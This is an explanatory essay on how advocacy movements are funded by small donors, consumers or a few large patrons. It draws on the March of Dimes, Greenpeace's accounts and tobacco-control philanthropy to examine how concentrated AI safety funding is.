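# Small-donor and consumer funding of advocacy movements, and its lessons for AI safety

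## How advocacy groups are paid for, and who pays for AI safety

An advocacy group is an organisation that tries to change what governments, companies or the public do. It has little to sell, so it depends on people and institutions to give it money, and most of those who would benefit from its success give nothing. Environmental, public-health and anti-nuclear groups have relied on coins sent by post, membership dues, product tie-ins and foundation grants, in very different proportions. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, relies mostly on grants from a few very rich donors.

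American charities as a whole, by contrast, get most of their donations from living individuals, who gave $394 billion of the $617 billion donated in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Foundations gave $117 billion, bequests $62 billion and companies $44 billion. The individuals' share has gradually shrunk, and at 64% it was the second-lowest on record, as Fortune (2026) reported. That share includes billionaires' gifts as well as small donations, so it overstates what small donors give by an unknown amount.

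### Where a group's money can come from

Small-donor funding is money from many people who each give a modest sum, so the group could survive losing any one of them. It includes one-off gifts, monthly payments and membership dues. The group's board and staff decide how to spend it, because a $30 gift rarely comes with conditions. A donor who dislikes the result can do little except stop giving, though some groups also give dues-paying members a vote.

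Small donations are expensive to collect. *Cost To Raise a Dollar (CTRD)* (2013) reproduces average costs for American charities from James Greenfield's 1999 book on fundraising. Finding new donors by post cost $1.00 to $1.25 for every dollar they gave, so a mailing to strangers at best broke even. Asking existing donors again cost 20 cents per dollar. Hilborn Charity eNews' *Understanding cost per dollar raised* gives rules of thumb of $1.00 to $1.50 for new donors and 40 to 75 cents for renewals.

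Measured returns can be even lower. Adrian Sargeant, Elaine Jay and Stephen Lee surveyed 150 of the largest British charities and found that each dollar spent on direct mail brought in 39 cents within a year, or about $2.56 spent per dollar raised, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Pyrrhic Fundraising*. The return was 44 cents across all direct marketing, which also includes television and print advertisements and face-to-face collectors. The study is old, and because it covered only one year, it included the cost of finding donors but missed most of what they gave later. But it covered only large charities, and a new, little-known group may well do worse.

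Whether recruiting small donors pays off depends mostly on how long they keep giving. Mal Warwick, who heads an American direct-marketing firm, has seen charities spend as much as $300 to find one new donor. Suppose that donor gives $50 a year and each renewal costs 20 cents per dollar raised. The group is $250 down after the first gift, clears $40 on each later one, and breaks even in the eighth year. If renewals cost 75 cents per dollar raised, it needs twenty further gifts to break even. If finding the donor had cost only Greenfield's $1.25 per dollar raised, the first renewal would have covered the loss.

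Some charities hire outside firms to raise money. Newsday, citing the state attorney general's figures, reported that campaigns by professional fundraisers registered in New York raised $1.58 billion in 2024, and that the firms took 25% of it in fees and expenses, up from 17% the year before. The share varies widely between campaigns. The NonProfit Times' *27% of Donations Paid for Commercial Fundraisers in N.Y* reports that, in an earlier year, charities received less than half the money in 42% of campaigns and lost money in 15%.

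Large gifts and grants are far cheaper to raise. Greenfield put the cost of raising a dollar at 5 to 10 cents for major gifts and 20 cents for applications to foundations and companies. A field runs on concentrated philanthropy when one or a few large donors or foundations supply most of its money. These donors decide what to support, or hire staff to decide. At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, a typical grant needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

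The comparison makes large gifts look somewhat better than they are, because not every group can get them. Warwick says that most of the major donors he sees started by giving $25, $50 or $100 in reply to a mailing, so some of the cost of mailing strangers is the cost of finding future large donors. Applying for grants also takes time that cost ratios don't include. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders choose AI safety grants together, says charitable applicants wait six months or more for a decision on average, though it gives this figure while advertising its own faster service. Its funders get advice from paid evaluators, pay a 5% fee on top of the grants, and can leave at any time. When two of them like the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving that round.

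Consumer-driven funding is money raised for a cause through purchases instead of gifts. In its best-known form, cause-related marketing, a company promises to give a cause a set amount when customers buy its product. The company picks the cause, the amount and the end date, and the customer decides only whether to buy. The group receiving the money lets the company use its name, but may spend very little cash, since the company pays for the packaging and advertisements.

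Companies and governments also give directly, often for a narrow purpose. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the AI company's product. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list from a platform for AI safety grants, lists further examples. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, has set aside $5 million for safety research, and start-ups qualify only if they do not sell AI training data. AI Forge, a programme of two American government research agencies, offers US universities awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Greenfield's figure of 20 cents on the dollar for grant applications also covers company money, but not government contracts.

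### Restricted grants and general support

A group may spend a restricted grant only on a named project, but it may spend general support on anything it does, including rent, accountants and staff salaries between projects. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made both kinds of grant. It recommended $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a small AI research group, and $75,000 to the National Academy of Sciences for one study on the future of biological databases. Unlike the Academy, which had to deliver its study, Timaeus could change its plans halfway through and keep the money.

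Many grants fall somewhere in between. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring success and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. These terms don't require a particular research result, but they do reward growth. Funders can also set conditions before anyone applies. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million in total, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, and invited proposals only on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer.

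A few conditions concern the recipient's conduct instead of its projects. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, and its funders declined to pay the part still outstanding. Small donors can stop giving for the same reason, but they seldom all do so on the same day.

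### What the money buys in AI safety

Technical researchers study how AI models work inside, try to train models that do what people intend, and build safeguards for when the training fails. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* maps this work by sorting the projects offered by four programmes that train newcomers. Such training is also a sizeable part of the field's budget. Policy groups draft rules, advise governments and collect evidence for both. Epoch AI tracks how fast AI is advancing, and the Institute for Law & AI has a team working on the European Union. Public campaigners try to win over voters and the press. One group, PauseAI, wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants, spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, according to its *Finances* page.

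### The funders

Coefficient Giving chooses and manages grants on behalf of wealthy donors. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence of their cost-effectiveness, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. In June 2017 the partnership became an independent organisation called Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying that it wanted to work for many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

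For most of its history, Coefficient Giving worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* on its website. The couple's Facebook fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion given so far, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Other donors are slowly catching up. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), they provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all its causes in 2025, so roughly four-fifths still came from one household.

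Manifund keeps the fullest public list of AI safety funders. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
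| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its stated upper limit for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published grant recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
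| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | A €50 million pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in the fund it replaced |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Longview Philanthropy, one of the larger funders, advises rich donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. Another, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so its giving draws on wealth held in AI company shares. It listed no AI safety grants for 2025. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not named the recipients. AI resilience is also broader than what most of the other funders call AI safety, since it covers defences against biological attack and the effects of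 AI on young people.

Almost all of the 2026 column is forecasts. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated in its July edition that Longview's figure for 2026 would be about $350 million, by doubling the half-year rise in its running total from $89 million to $266 million. By November that estimate was replaced with Longview's own target of $200 million, since removed. Coefficient's forecasts have moved just as far. In March its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. In September the organisation said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, and that it had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

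Money that Coefficient commits in 2026 may not all be paid out that year, and some may reach groups in 2028. It has promised Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Spreading payments this way would also explain why the figures for 2026 don't seem to add up. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts Coefficient's giving for 2026 at $2 billion across all causes, about half of it for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half can't cover more than $1 billion for AI, more than $150 million for biosecurity and all its work on farm animals unless part of the AI money goes out in later years.

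The $409 million figure for Coefficient's 2025 giving is also approximate. Manifund added together the grants from two of Coefficient's public funds, and $85 million came from one that covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own total for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) is $351 million. Technical AI safety grants made up $157 million of its 2025 giving, up from $46 million in 2024.

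### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient supplied $409 million of the $566 million listed for 2025, or 72%. For 2026, its share is $1,000 million of $1,852 million, or 54%. These shares don't show how the rest of the funding is divided, and a count of funders treats large and small ones alike. Manifund's database of past grants lists more than 800 funders, most of whom contribute very little to the field's budget.

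The effective number of funders combines the two. Take each funder's share of the total, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the result. Ten funders giving equally have shares of 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the answer is ten. When the shares are unequal, squaring makes the large ones count for more and the answer falls below the plain count. For 2025:

- Coefficient's share is 0.722, which squared is 0.522.
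- Longview's share is 0.106, which squared is 0.011.
- The other six funders with a figure for that year add about 0.008 between them.
- The sum is 0.541, and 1 ÷ 0.541 is about 1.8.

Eight funders gave money in 2025, but the field was about as concentrated as if slightly fewer than two equal funders had paid for everything. For 2026, Coefficient's squared share drops to 0.292. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012, and the other ten funders together about 0.008. The sum is 0.330, which gives an effective number of funders of 3.0. Both years fall well within the definition of concentrated philanthropy.

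The rise from 1.8 to 3.0 depends heavily on money that has not yet appeared. Without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, the 2026 number is 2.4 and Coefficient's share is 62%. Returning Longview's figure to $350 million raises the number to 3.3.

Some rows also overlap. Moskovitz put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year, nearly half of the round's total, and tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving those sums to Coefficient's row, where most of the couple's money is already counted, lowers the effective number to 2.9. Tallinn also gives through both of the smaller funds. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, so the list may count some dollars twice. Manifund thinks the repeats do not change the overall picture, and the arithmetic supports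 this.

The table's omissions could matter more. It has no row for AI companies' own safety teams or for governments, although the UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from companies and foundations. The totals also exclude computing power that the chip maker NVIDIA has promised for British safety and security research and values at $250 million over five years. Manifund keeps that separate. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, whose accounts show $26.7 million in grants to charities in 2025. If all of that went to AI safety, including it would cut Coefficient's share for the year to 69% and raise the effective number to 2.0.

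A group can receive many donations and still rely heavily on one donor, so counting donors can mislead. The institute has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014, but one, from the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, was so much larger than the others that the institute calls him its largest donor "by far". A fund built from that gift covered much of its spending in 2025. The institute refuses money from governments and AI companies.

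New donors are arriving slowly. According to the July list's compiler, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and public attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Since then, Astralis, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, and a fund set up by the German investor Jan Beckers have joined the field. Both draw on wealthy people. The older funders' fortunes may be less separate from the AI industry than they appear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI.

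A figure for the whole field can also hide how much a single group depends on one source. GiveWell limits funding from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses. Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder, so Resolution's effective number of funders is one, though it hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later.

Small donors have few ways to take part in this system. Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds start at $100,000. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund take donations from the public, but together they account for less than 1% of the money expected in 2026. Longview is closing its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* promoted to small donors.

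## The case for many small donors

People who favour small-donor funding usually argue first that it keeps a group independent, because no single donor among thousands can stop it from taking a position. Greenpeace's German organisation had 616,359 paying supporters at the end of 2024, according to Greenpeace Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024*, and received €88.2 million in donations that year, or about €143 per supporter. The typical supporter gave somewhat less, because the total includes €2.5 million from lotteries and gifts of €10,000 or more from 65 people. One cancelled payment makes no difference to an organisation of that size. By contrast, the AI research organisation Resolution depends on a single funder, Coefficient Giving.

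Small donors can still leave together. If a position offends a tenth of them, the group may lose a tenth of its income. Its staff know this before they take the position and can decide to accept the loss, an option that a group with one funder doesn't have.

Donors are also voters, and some of them volunteer. According to Greenpeace UK's *Impact Report 2025*, nearly 40,000 people emailed British ministers in 2025 to demand faster ratification of the Global Ocean Treaty, and almost every MP who spoke in a debate on it had heard from Greenpeace supporters. A foundation could have paid for the campaign's research but not supplied the constituents. These are Greenpeace's own claims, however, and many of the 40,000 may never have given money, since sending an email is free. Britain began to ratify the treaty that September, too late to be among the first 60 countries.

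A broad base of donors also lets a group turn down money that might compromise it. Greenpeace takes nothing from governments, political parties or companies, and argues that its independence "gives this organisation credibility". This is a limited argument for small donors, because a group can refuse compromising money whenever it has enough from another source. The Future of Life Institute has done so largely on one man's gift. But a group with many small donors can also refuse money from the next wealthy donor.

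Finally, the public will sometimes pay for work that institutions consider too risky. The argument is that foundations have trustees, lawyers and reputations to protect, so they avoid work that could end in court or in public failure. In AI safety, this would apply most obviously to a group like PauseAI. In 2025, Greenpeace climbers fixed a giant canvas to a working Shell gas platform. Greenpeace International, the network's coordinating body, has a "high tolerance for litigation risk", according to its *Annual Financial Report 2025*, even with a pipeline company pursuing it for millions of dollars in damages. Small donors have also paid for other kinds of risk, most famously a vaccine.

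### The March of Dimes

Polio is a viral infection that mostly struck children and left some of them paralysed. The United States had 27,000 cases and 6,000 deaths in 1916 (National Archives, *The dimes that saved lives*, 2011). Franklin D. Roosevelt, who caught the disease in 1921, bought a spa at Warm Springs, Georgia, and set up a charity to treat patients there. From 1934, towns across the country held balls on his birthday to raise money. The first year's balls brought in over $1 million and later ones about $1 million a year, which Warm Springs shared with the host towns (National Archives, *Found in the Archives*, 2013).

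In 1938 President Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to mail their loose change to the White House, and called the appeal a "march of dimes". A dime (ten cents) was worth about $1.71 in recent money, by the estimate in Smithsonian Magazine's *People Mailed Dimes 'By The Truck Load' to FDR's White House*. The White House received 2,680,000 dimes in the first month, according to cultureNOW's *March of Dimes*.

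That comes to $268,000, about a quarter of what the balls raised in a year. In 1945 the annual campaign brought in $18.9 million, about seventy times the value of those first coins. By then the campaign was organized rather than spontaneous. Carl Byoir, a public-relations specialist, had guided the early fundraising, according to EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins*, and celebrities promoted it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *March of Dimes* describes collection cans on diner counters and in cinemas and schools.

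The foundation also had about 3,000 local chapters and volunteers who would knock on doors. In January 1950 the chapter in Phoenix, Arizona, asked residents to leave their porch lights on if they wanted to give. Women walked from house to house one evening and collected about $45,000. Other chapters copied the idea, which became a national event called the Mothers' March, as the historian David Oshinsky recounts in *Polio: An American Story* (2005).

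Much of the money paid for patients' treatment. Some went to laboratories, including one run by Jonas Salk at the University of Pittsburgh. In 1948 the foundation began paying Salk and several other researchers to sort samples of the virus into types, because immunity to one type doesn't protect against the others. They confirmed there were three. Salk then grew all three, killed them with formaldehyde and used the result as a vaccine.

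Several leading virologists distrusted the killed-virus vaccine. Albert Sabin, whose research the foundation also funded, thought that only a weakened live virus would give lasting protection, and wanted to wait for one. The foundation's own immunisation committee also hesitated. In 1953 Basil O'Connor, the foundation's head and Roosevelt's former law partner, set up a new committee whose members were more willing to go ahead.

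The trial began in April 1954 and involved about 1.8 million children. In some areas, doctors vaccinated second-graders and compared them with first- and third-graders who received nothing. In others, children received either the vaccine or a dummy injection at random, and neither their parents nor their doctors knew which. Thomas Francis, the epidemiologist who ran the evaluation, reported the results in 1955. In the randomised areas, where the results are more trustworthy, 33 of about 200,000 vaccinated children had developed paralytic polio, compared with 115 of about 200,000 who got the dummy injection. The vaccine prevented roughly 71% of paralytic cases.

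The foundation spent about $7.5 million on the trial, and about 220,000 volunteers helped run it. O'Connor also committed $9 million to buying vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked, so that manufacturers would have doses ready. If the trial had failed, the foundation would have been left with useless vaccine.

This fits the claim that the public will pay for risks that experts won't take, but not perfectly. O'Connor and a committee he picked chose Salk's vaccine over Sabin's, not the people who put dimes in cans. The dimes let him risk money without asking a government department or a rich patron, but a more cautious president of the same foundation could have used that freedom to wait.

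A common objection is that polio drew far more money than its share of disease justified. PBS's *Polio Crusade* ranks it as a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis, heart disease, cancer, cerebral palsy or muscular dystrophy. PBS also puts polio at 100,000 cases a year, which is too high for new infections. The country reported 57,628 in 1952, its worst year, and cultureNOW gives a total of just over 415,000 for 1937 to 1955, or about 22,000 a year. These lower figures strengthen the objection. Oshinsky adds that in the 1940s and 1950s accidents killed ten times as many American children as polio did, and cancer three times as many. Polio had an advantage with small donors because they respond to posters, and a child in leg braces is a more effective subject for one than a middle-aged man with heart disease.

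The foundation's defenders reasonably reply that the number of patients is a poor guide to where the next dollar should go, because what that dollar can achieve also matters. In 1949 a Harvard team, also funded by the foundation, grew poliovirus in tissue other than nerve, which made a safe vaccine much easier to produce. Nobody had a comparable plan for preventing heart disease. By 1962 the United States reported fewer than 1,000 cases of polio, and the foundation had already moved on to birth defects.

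But the reply is much more convincing in hindsight. In 1938 nobody knew how to make a safe vaccine, and the first two attempts, tested on thousands of children in 1935, had ended in disaster. Donors gave because polio frightened them and the advertising was excellent, and they were partly lucky that polio turned out to be a disease that money could beat. Nobody knows, either, how much of the money would otherwise have gone to cancer or heart disease.

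### Greenpeace's accounts

Unlike the March of Dimes, which could promise its donors an end to polio, Greenpeace has raised money from the public since the 1970s for campaigns that mostly have no definite end. It consists of 25 independent national and regional organisations and a coordinating body in Amsterdam, Greenpeace International, which runs the ships. Greenpeace accepts grants from private foundations as well as gifts from individuals. Greenpeace International screens large private gifts and refuses or returns any that might compromise its independence or divert it from its priorities.

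The rule has some grey areas in practice. Greenpeace UK's largest supporters include the Postcode Lottery, which raises money by selling tickets to players, and Greenpeace UK praises this money for coming without restrictions. It also thanks the Glastonbury music festival for a "generous donation" in 2026. Neither is the kind of company that Greenpeace campaigns against, and the rule is presumably aimed at those companies. But Greenpeace UK's money does not come only from small gifts, since it also thanks the European Climate Foundation and about two dozen other foundations and trusts.

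The Greenpeace network had more than 3 million donors in 2025, according to Greenpeace Luxembourg's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). Its combined income is harder to find. The coordinating body's income was €116.9 million, but €109.7 million of that came from national organisations, which had raised it from their own supporters. The German organisation, Greenpeace e.V., alone received €100.9 million in contributions and donations in 2025, up 14% from 2024, according to its profit and loss account (*Gewinn- und Verlustrechnung*).

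The British accounts give a fuller breakdown.

| Greenpeace UK, £ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and donations from supporters | 27.8 | 27.2 |
| Legacies | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Grants | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Events and other | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Total income | 38.0 | 38.9 |
| Spending on fundraising | 6.2 | 6.9 |

Supporters' subscriptions and donations made up 70% of income in 2025, and grants 8%. All of the growth in income came from gifts left in wills, although the fundraising director thanked supporters for donations that "enabled us to grow our income". Without these legacies, income would have fallen from £32.2 million to £31.5 million.

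Those legacies came from 171 people, who left an average of about £43,000 each. So a group famous for small donations got almost a fifth of its income from large ones. This doesn't weaken the argument about independence much, since somebody who leaves money in a will can't threaten to withhold the next gift. But it makes the group's income less predictable, because the group can't control when legacies arrive.

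Greenpeace UK spent 18 pence on fundraising for each pound of income in 2025. Greenpeace Germany spent 15 cents per euro received, 10 on advertising for donors (€10.0 million) and 5 on looking after existing supporters (€4.8 million). Raising a dollar from strangers by post costs far more, at a dollar or above. Both organisations are decades old, and most of their income comes from people they recruited years ago, or from those people's wills. A new group would have to pay the recruitment costs first.

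The cost also depends on what counts as fundraising. Greenpeace UK spent another £6.3 million on "campaign and supporter communications", some of which must help to keep people giving. If all of it counted, the cost would be 34 pence per pound. Fundraising costs also rose by 12% in 2025, while supporters' own donations fell by 2%.

A group that relies on small donors is likely to have a hard year when households do. Greenpeace Aotearoa (2025) wrote of New Zealand's recession, "When people are short of cash so are we." It let new supporters sign up for smaller regular gifts, and ended 2024 with slightly more regular donors and its best retention rates yet. Greenpeace France (2025) also got through 2024, with €31.5 million, because larger average gifts and generous bequests made up for an apparent drop in the number of donors. But in March 2026 it announced plans to cut its staff from 138 full-time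 posts to 106 and blamed weaker growth in donations, according to RFI's *Greenpeace France announces job cuts amid falling donations* (2026).

The network spreads some of this risk between countries, though less evenly than one might expect with 3 million donors. Germany supplied €35.9 million of the €109.7 million that national organisations sent to Amsterdam in 2025, about a third. If each national organisation counts as one funder, the coordinating body has an effective number of funders of about 6.7. That is far better than AI safety's 1.8, and each national organisation has many donors of its own. But a fall in German donations would still hurt campaigns in countries where few people can afford to give.

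### The "protest business"

The political scientists Grant Jordan and William Maloney argued in *The Protest Business?* (1997) that large campaign groups treat their supporters much as companies treat customers. They surveyed members of Friends of the Earth and of Amnesty International's British section. The groups recruited members through direct mail and advertising, chose the issues centrally, and left the campaigning to paid staff. Most supporters never met one another and had no real say beyond choosing to stop paying.

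Greenpeace Germany fits this description closely. Its highest body, an assembly of 40 voting members, elects a supervisory board of up to seven people, and the board appoints the executives. Supporters who volunteer in local groups can help choose ten of the 40 members or stand for those seats. The rest of the 616,359 people who fund the organisation have no vote.

This is awkward for the case for small donors, because its supporters praise the same freedom from donors that Jordan and Maloney describe. If no donor can steer a group, none can correct it either, so whether that freedom is good depends on how far one trusts the staff. A large funder can at least read the budget, question the director and ask for changes before the next payment.

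Jordan and Maloney were less hostile to the groups than their title suggests. Many of the members they surveyed did not want meetings or committee work and were content to pay professionals to campaign for them. On this view, subscribing is a sensible division of labour. Giving members votes could also make matters worse, since few members of most large societies vote and a small organised faction could take over. Both points are fair, but they defend small donations only as a source of money. If supporters want no further part in the campaign, a group can't also present them to politicians as a large body of committed citizens.

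The other half of the argument concerns turnover. People who join because of a leaflet or a chat in the street often have little attachment to the group, so many leave quickly and the group has to keep paying to recruit replacements. This can leave it vulnerable when recruiting becomes harder, as it did in France. In September 2025 the country's highest civil court ruled that environmental groups could not use a type of short-term contract on which Greenpeace France had employed its street fundraisers. According to Ecostylia's *Greenpeace France*, the group had to cut back sharply on the street teams that brought in new donors, and it named the ruling as one cause of its difficulties. A group whose supporters stayed for decades would have had more time to adapt.

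Donor turnover varies, however. About 80% of Greenpeace Luxembourg's 8,053 donors give regularly, and its number of donors fell by only 4% in 2025, although that net figure could hide larger numbers of people leaving and joining. New Zealand's record retention during a recession is better evidence that a group can reduce turnover, in that case by asking for less money and improving its telephone calls.

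### Developing members instead of collecting them

The political scientist Hahrie Han tested whether groups can get more from their members than money and signatures. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she studied local chapters of two national associations, one for the environment and one for health. She paired chapters that had many active members with chapters that had few, choosing pairs from similar communities so that local wealth or politics was less likely to explain the difference. She observed the chapters at work, interviewed their leaders and surveyed their members.

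The chapters differed in what they asked people to do. Some, which Han calls "lone wolves", relied on a few experts who did nearly everything themselves. Others concentrated on mobilising, which means getting as many people as possible to do something easy, such as signing a petition, and letting each person decide how much to do. The most active chapters both mobilised and organised. They gave volunteers responsibility for real work, put them in teams, coached them and talked with them afterwards about how it had gone. People who had come for one event often became leaders who recruited others.

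Han concluded that groups help create commitment. Mobilisers look for people who are already motivated and make it easy for them to act, while organisers try to make people more motivated and capable. Three field experiments that Han published in 2016 are consistent with this conclusion. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others or come to meetings when the group approached them more personally, as people it had a relationship with.

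This answers part of Jordan and Maloney's criticism. Supporters who never do anything may be passive because nobody has asked them to do anything interesting. But the study has limits as a defence of small-donor funding. Han chose a small number of chapters because of how active they already were, so good local leaders might explain both the coaching and the activity. The book measures how much people did, but doesn't show whether their activity changed any law. It also doesn't follow people who had only ever given money, who may well be harder to draw in than people who have been to a meeting.

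It also suggests that most of Greenpeace's donors are far from being activists. Greenpeace Germany has about 6,000 volunteers, equal to 1% of its paying supporters, and the whole network has over 55,000, or less than 2% of its donors. Greenpeace Luxembourg has 400 volunteers and about 8,000 donors, a ratio of about 5%. To match that, Greenpeace Germany would need about 31,000 volunteers. Under Han's approach, it would also need enough trained leaders in its roughly 90 local groups to give each volunteer something worth doing.

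## The case for a few large donors

The case for large donors begins with the free-rider problem. A campaign for cleaner air helps everyone, whether or not they gave money to it. Economists call such a benefit a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that most people therefore leave others to pay, even when they badly want the result.

Suppose a clean-air law is worth $100 to each of a million people, and a $10 million campaign would win it. They would all be better off if each paid $10. But one person's $10 is a millionth of the budget and almost certainly won't decide whether the law passes, so each person does better by keeping it and hoping the others pay. If enough people reason this way, they all miss out on a law worth $100 million in total.

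A donor with $10 million to give is in a different position, because the campaign may not happen without that gift. Olson noticed something similar in industries with one or two giant companies, which gain so much from a favourable law that they will pay most of the lobbying costs themselves, while their smaller rivals benefit for free. A philanthropist may gain nothing personally, but can see that the gift makes a difference.

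Taken literally, Olson's argument underestimates people's willingness to give. More than 3 million people give to Greenpeace, although none of them can expect their own payment to change the outcome. People also give out of conviction, or because a neighbour asks them to. The argument better explains why advocacy groups raise less than their causes are worth to the public, and why many never get started.

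### Who pays to start a group

Olson thought that large groups could get people to pay by compelling them, as some trade unions did, or by offering members something outsiders couldn't have. The main American association for retired people and its sister group for teachers grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, largely by selling medical insurance and holidays. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, asked whether other groups had done the same. He surveyed national membership groups concerned with public policy, excluding unions and companies, and 564 replied. Of these, 117 were citizen groups, which anyone could join whatever their job.

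Only about 15% of citizen groups offered insurance as the pensioners did, and insurance commissions and personal services brought in about 1% of citizen groups' revenue. They found patrons instead. About 89% of citizen groups needed outside money to start, compared with 34% of groups whose members worked in profit-making businesses. Most kept some link with their patrons afterwards. In 1980 the average citizen group got 36% of its revenue from dues and 43% from outside individuals, foundations, governments and other associations.

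Wealthy individuals were the patrons most willing to take risks. Among groups that had received money from individuals, 42% got it as start-up money with no other kind of patron involved, compared with 16% for foundations and 13% for government. This partly supports the claim that institutions avoid risky work, but in Walker's data it was mostly rich people who took the risk instead.

He also described what could happen when a patron withdrew. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical campus group, had over 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966 and more than 300 full-time organisers, but its main income was grants from the United Auto Workers union. When the group became too radical for the union and the grants ended, its staff and central office collapsed almost at once.

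The survey can't show how many groups would have managed without patrons. It reached only groups that still existed in 1980, and patrons may have picked the ones most likely to last. Some patrons also arrived after the main victory. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly began after 1965, when Congress created Medicare. Walker left out research centres without members, and such centres receive much of the money in AI safety. They collect no dues, so they presumably depend on patrons even more.

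### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and smoking

Campaigns against smoking faced a severe free-rider problem. Millions of nonsmokers would each gain a little from smoke-free restaurants, while a few cigarette companies stood to lose a lot and could afford lobbyists. Bridgespan's *Audacious Philanthropy* describes nonsmokers' rights groups that still grew quickly in the 1970s, funded largely by concerned citizens. By 1992, more than 500 towns and cities had passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers. But in the early 1990s the national decline in smoking stalled, and more high-school students started smoking.

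The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health foundation, began working on tobacco in 1991 and had spent nearly $700 million by 2009, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft review. It started with research on which policies reduce smoking, which no foundation had seriously funded before. One grant went to the economist Frank Chaloupka, who showed that higher prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults. Campaigners used his work to argue for cigarette taxes. Another researcher, John Slade, searched court documents and industry papers for evidence that nicotine met the legal definition of a drug. The Food and Drug Administration cited him in 1996 when it set out to regulate nicotine.

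The largest programme, SmokeLess States, supported coalitions of health groups in 48 states between 1993 and 2004. Accounts of its cost range from $88 million to $104 million. From 2000 the coalitions had to work only on changing policy, mainly cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. The foundation, one of the largest donors in the field, could not pay for lobbying, so it required the coalitions to raise matching money elsewhere for that work. Thirty-five of the states raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51 cents a pack.

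The foundation also gave the movement a central national organization, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, with a first grant of $20 million in 1996. A later grant supplied $10 million of the campaign's $15 million annual budget, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block*. The campaign was soon speaking for people who had not asked it to. One of its leaders helped state attorneys general negotiate with the cigarette companies, and many other campaigners were furious that anyone was negotiating.

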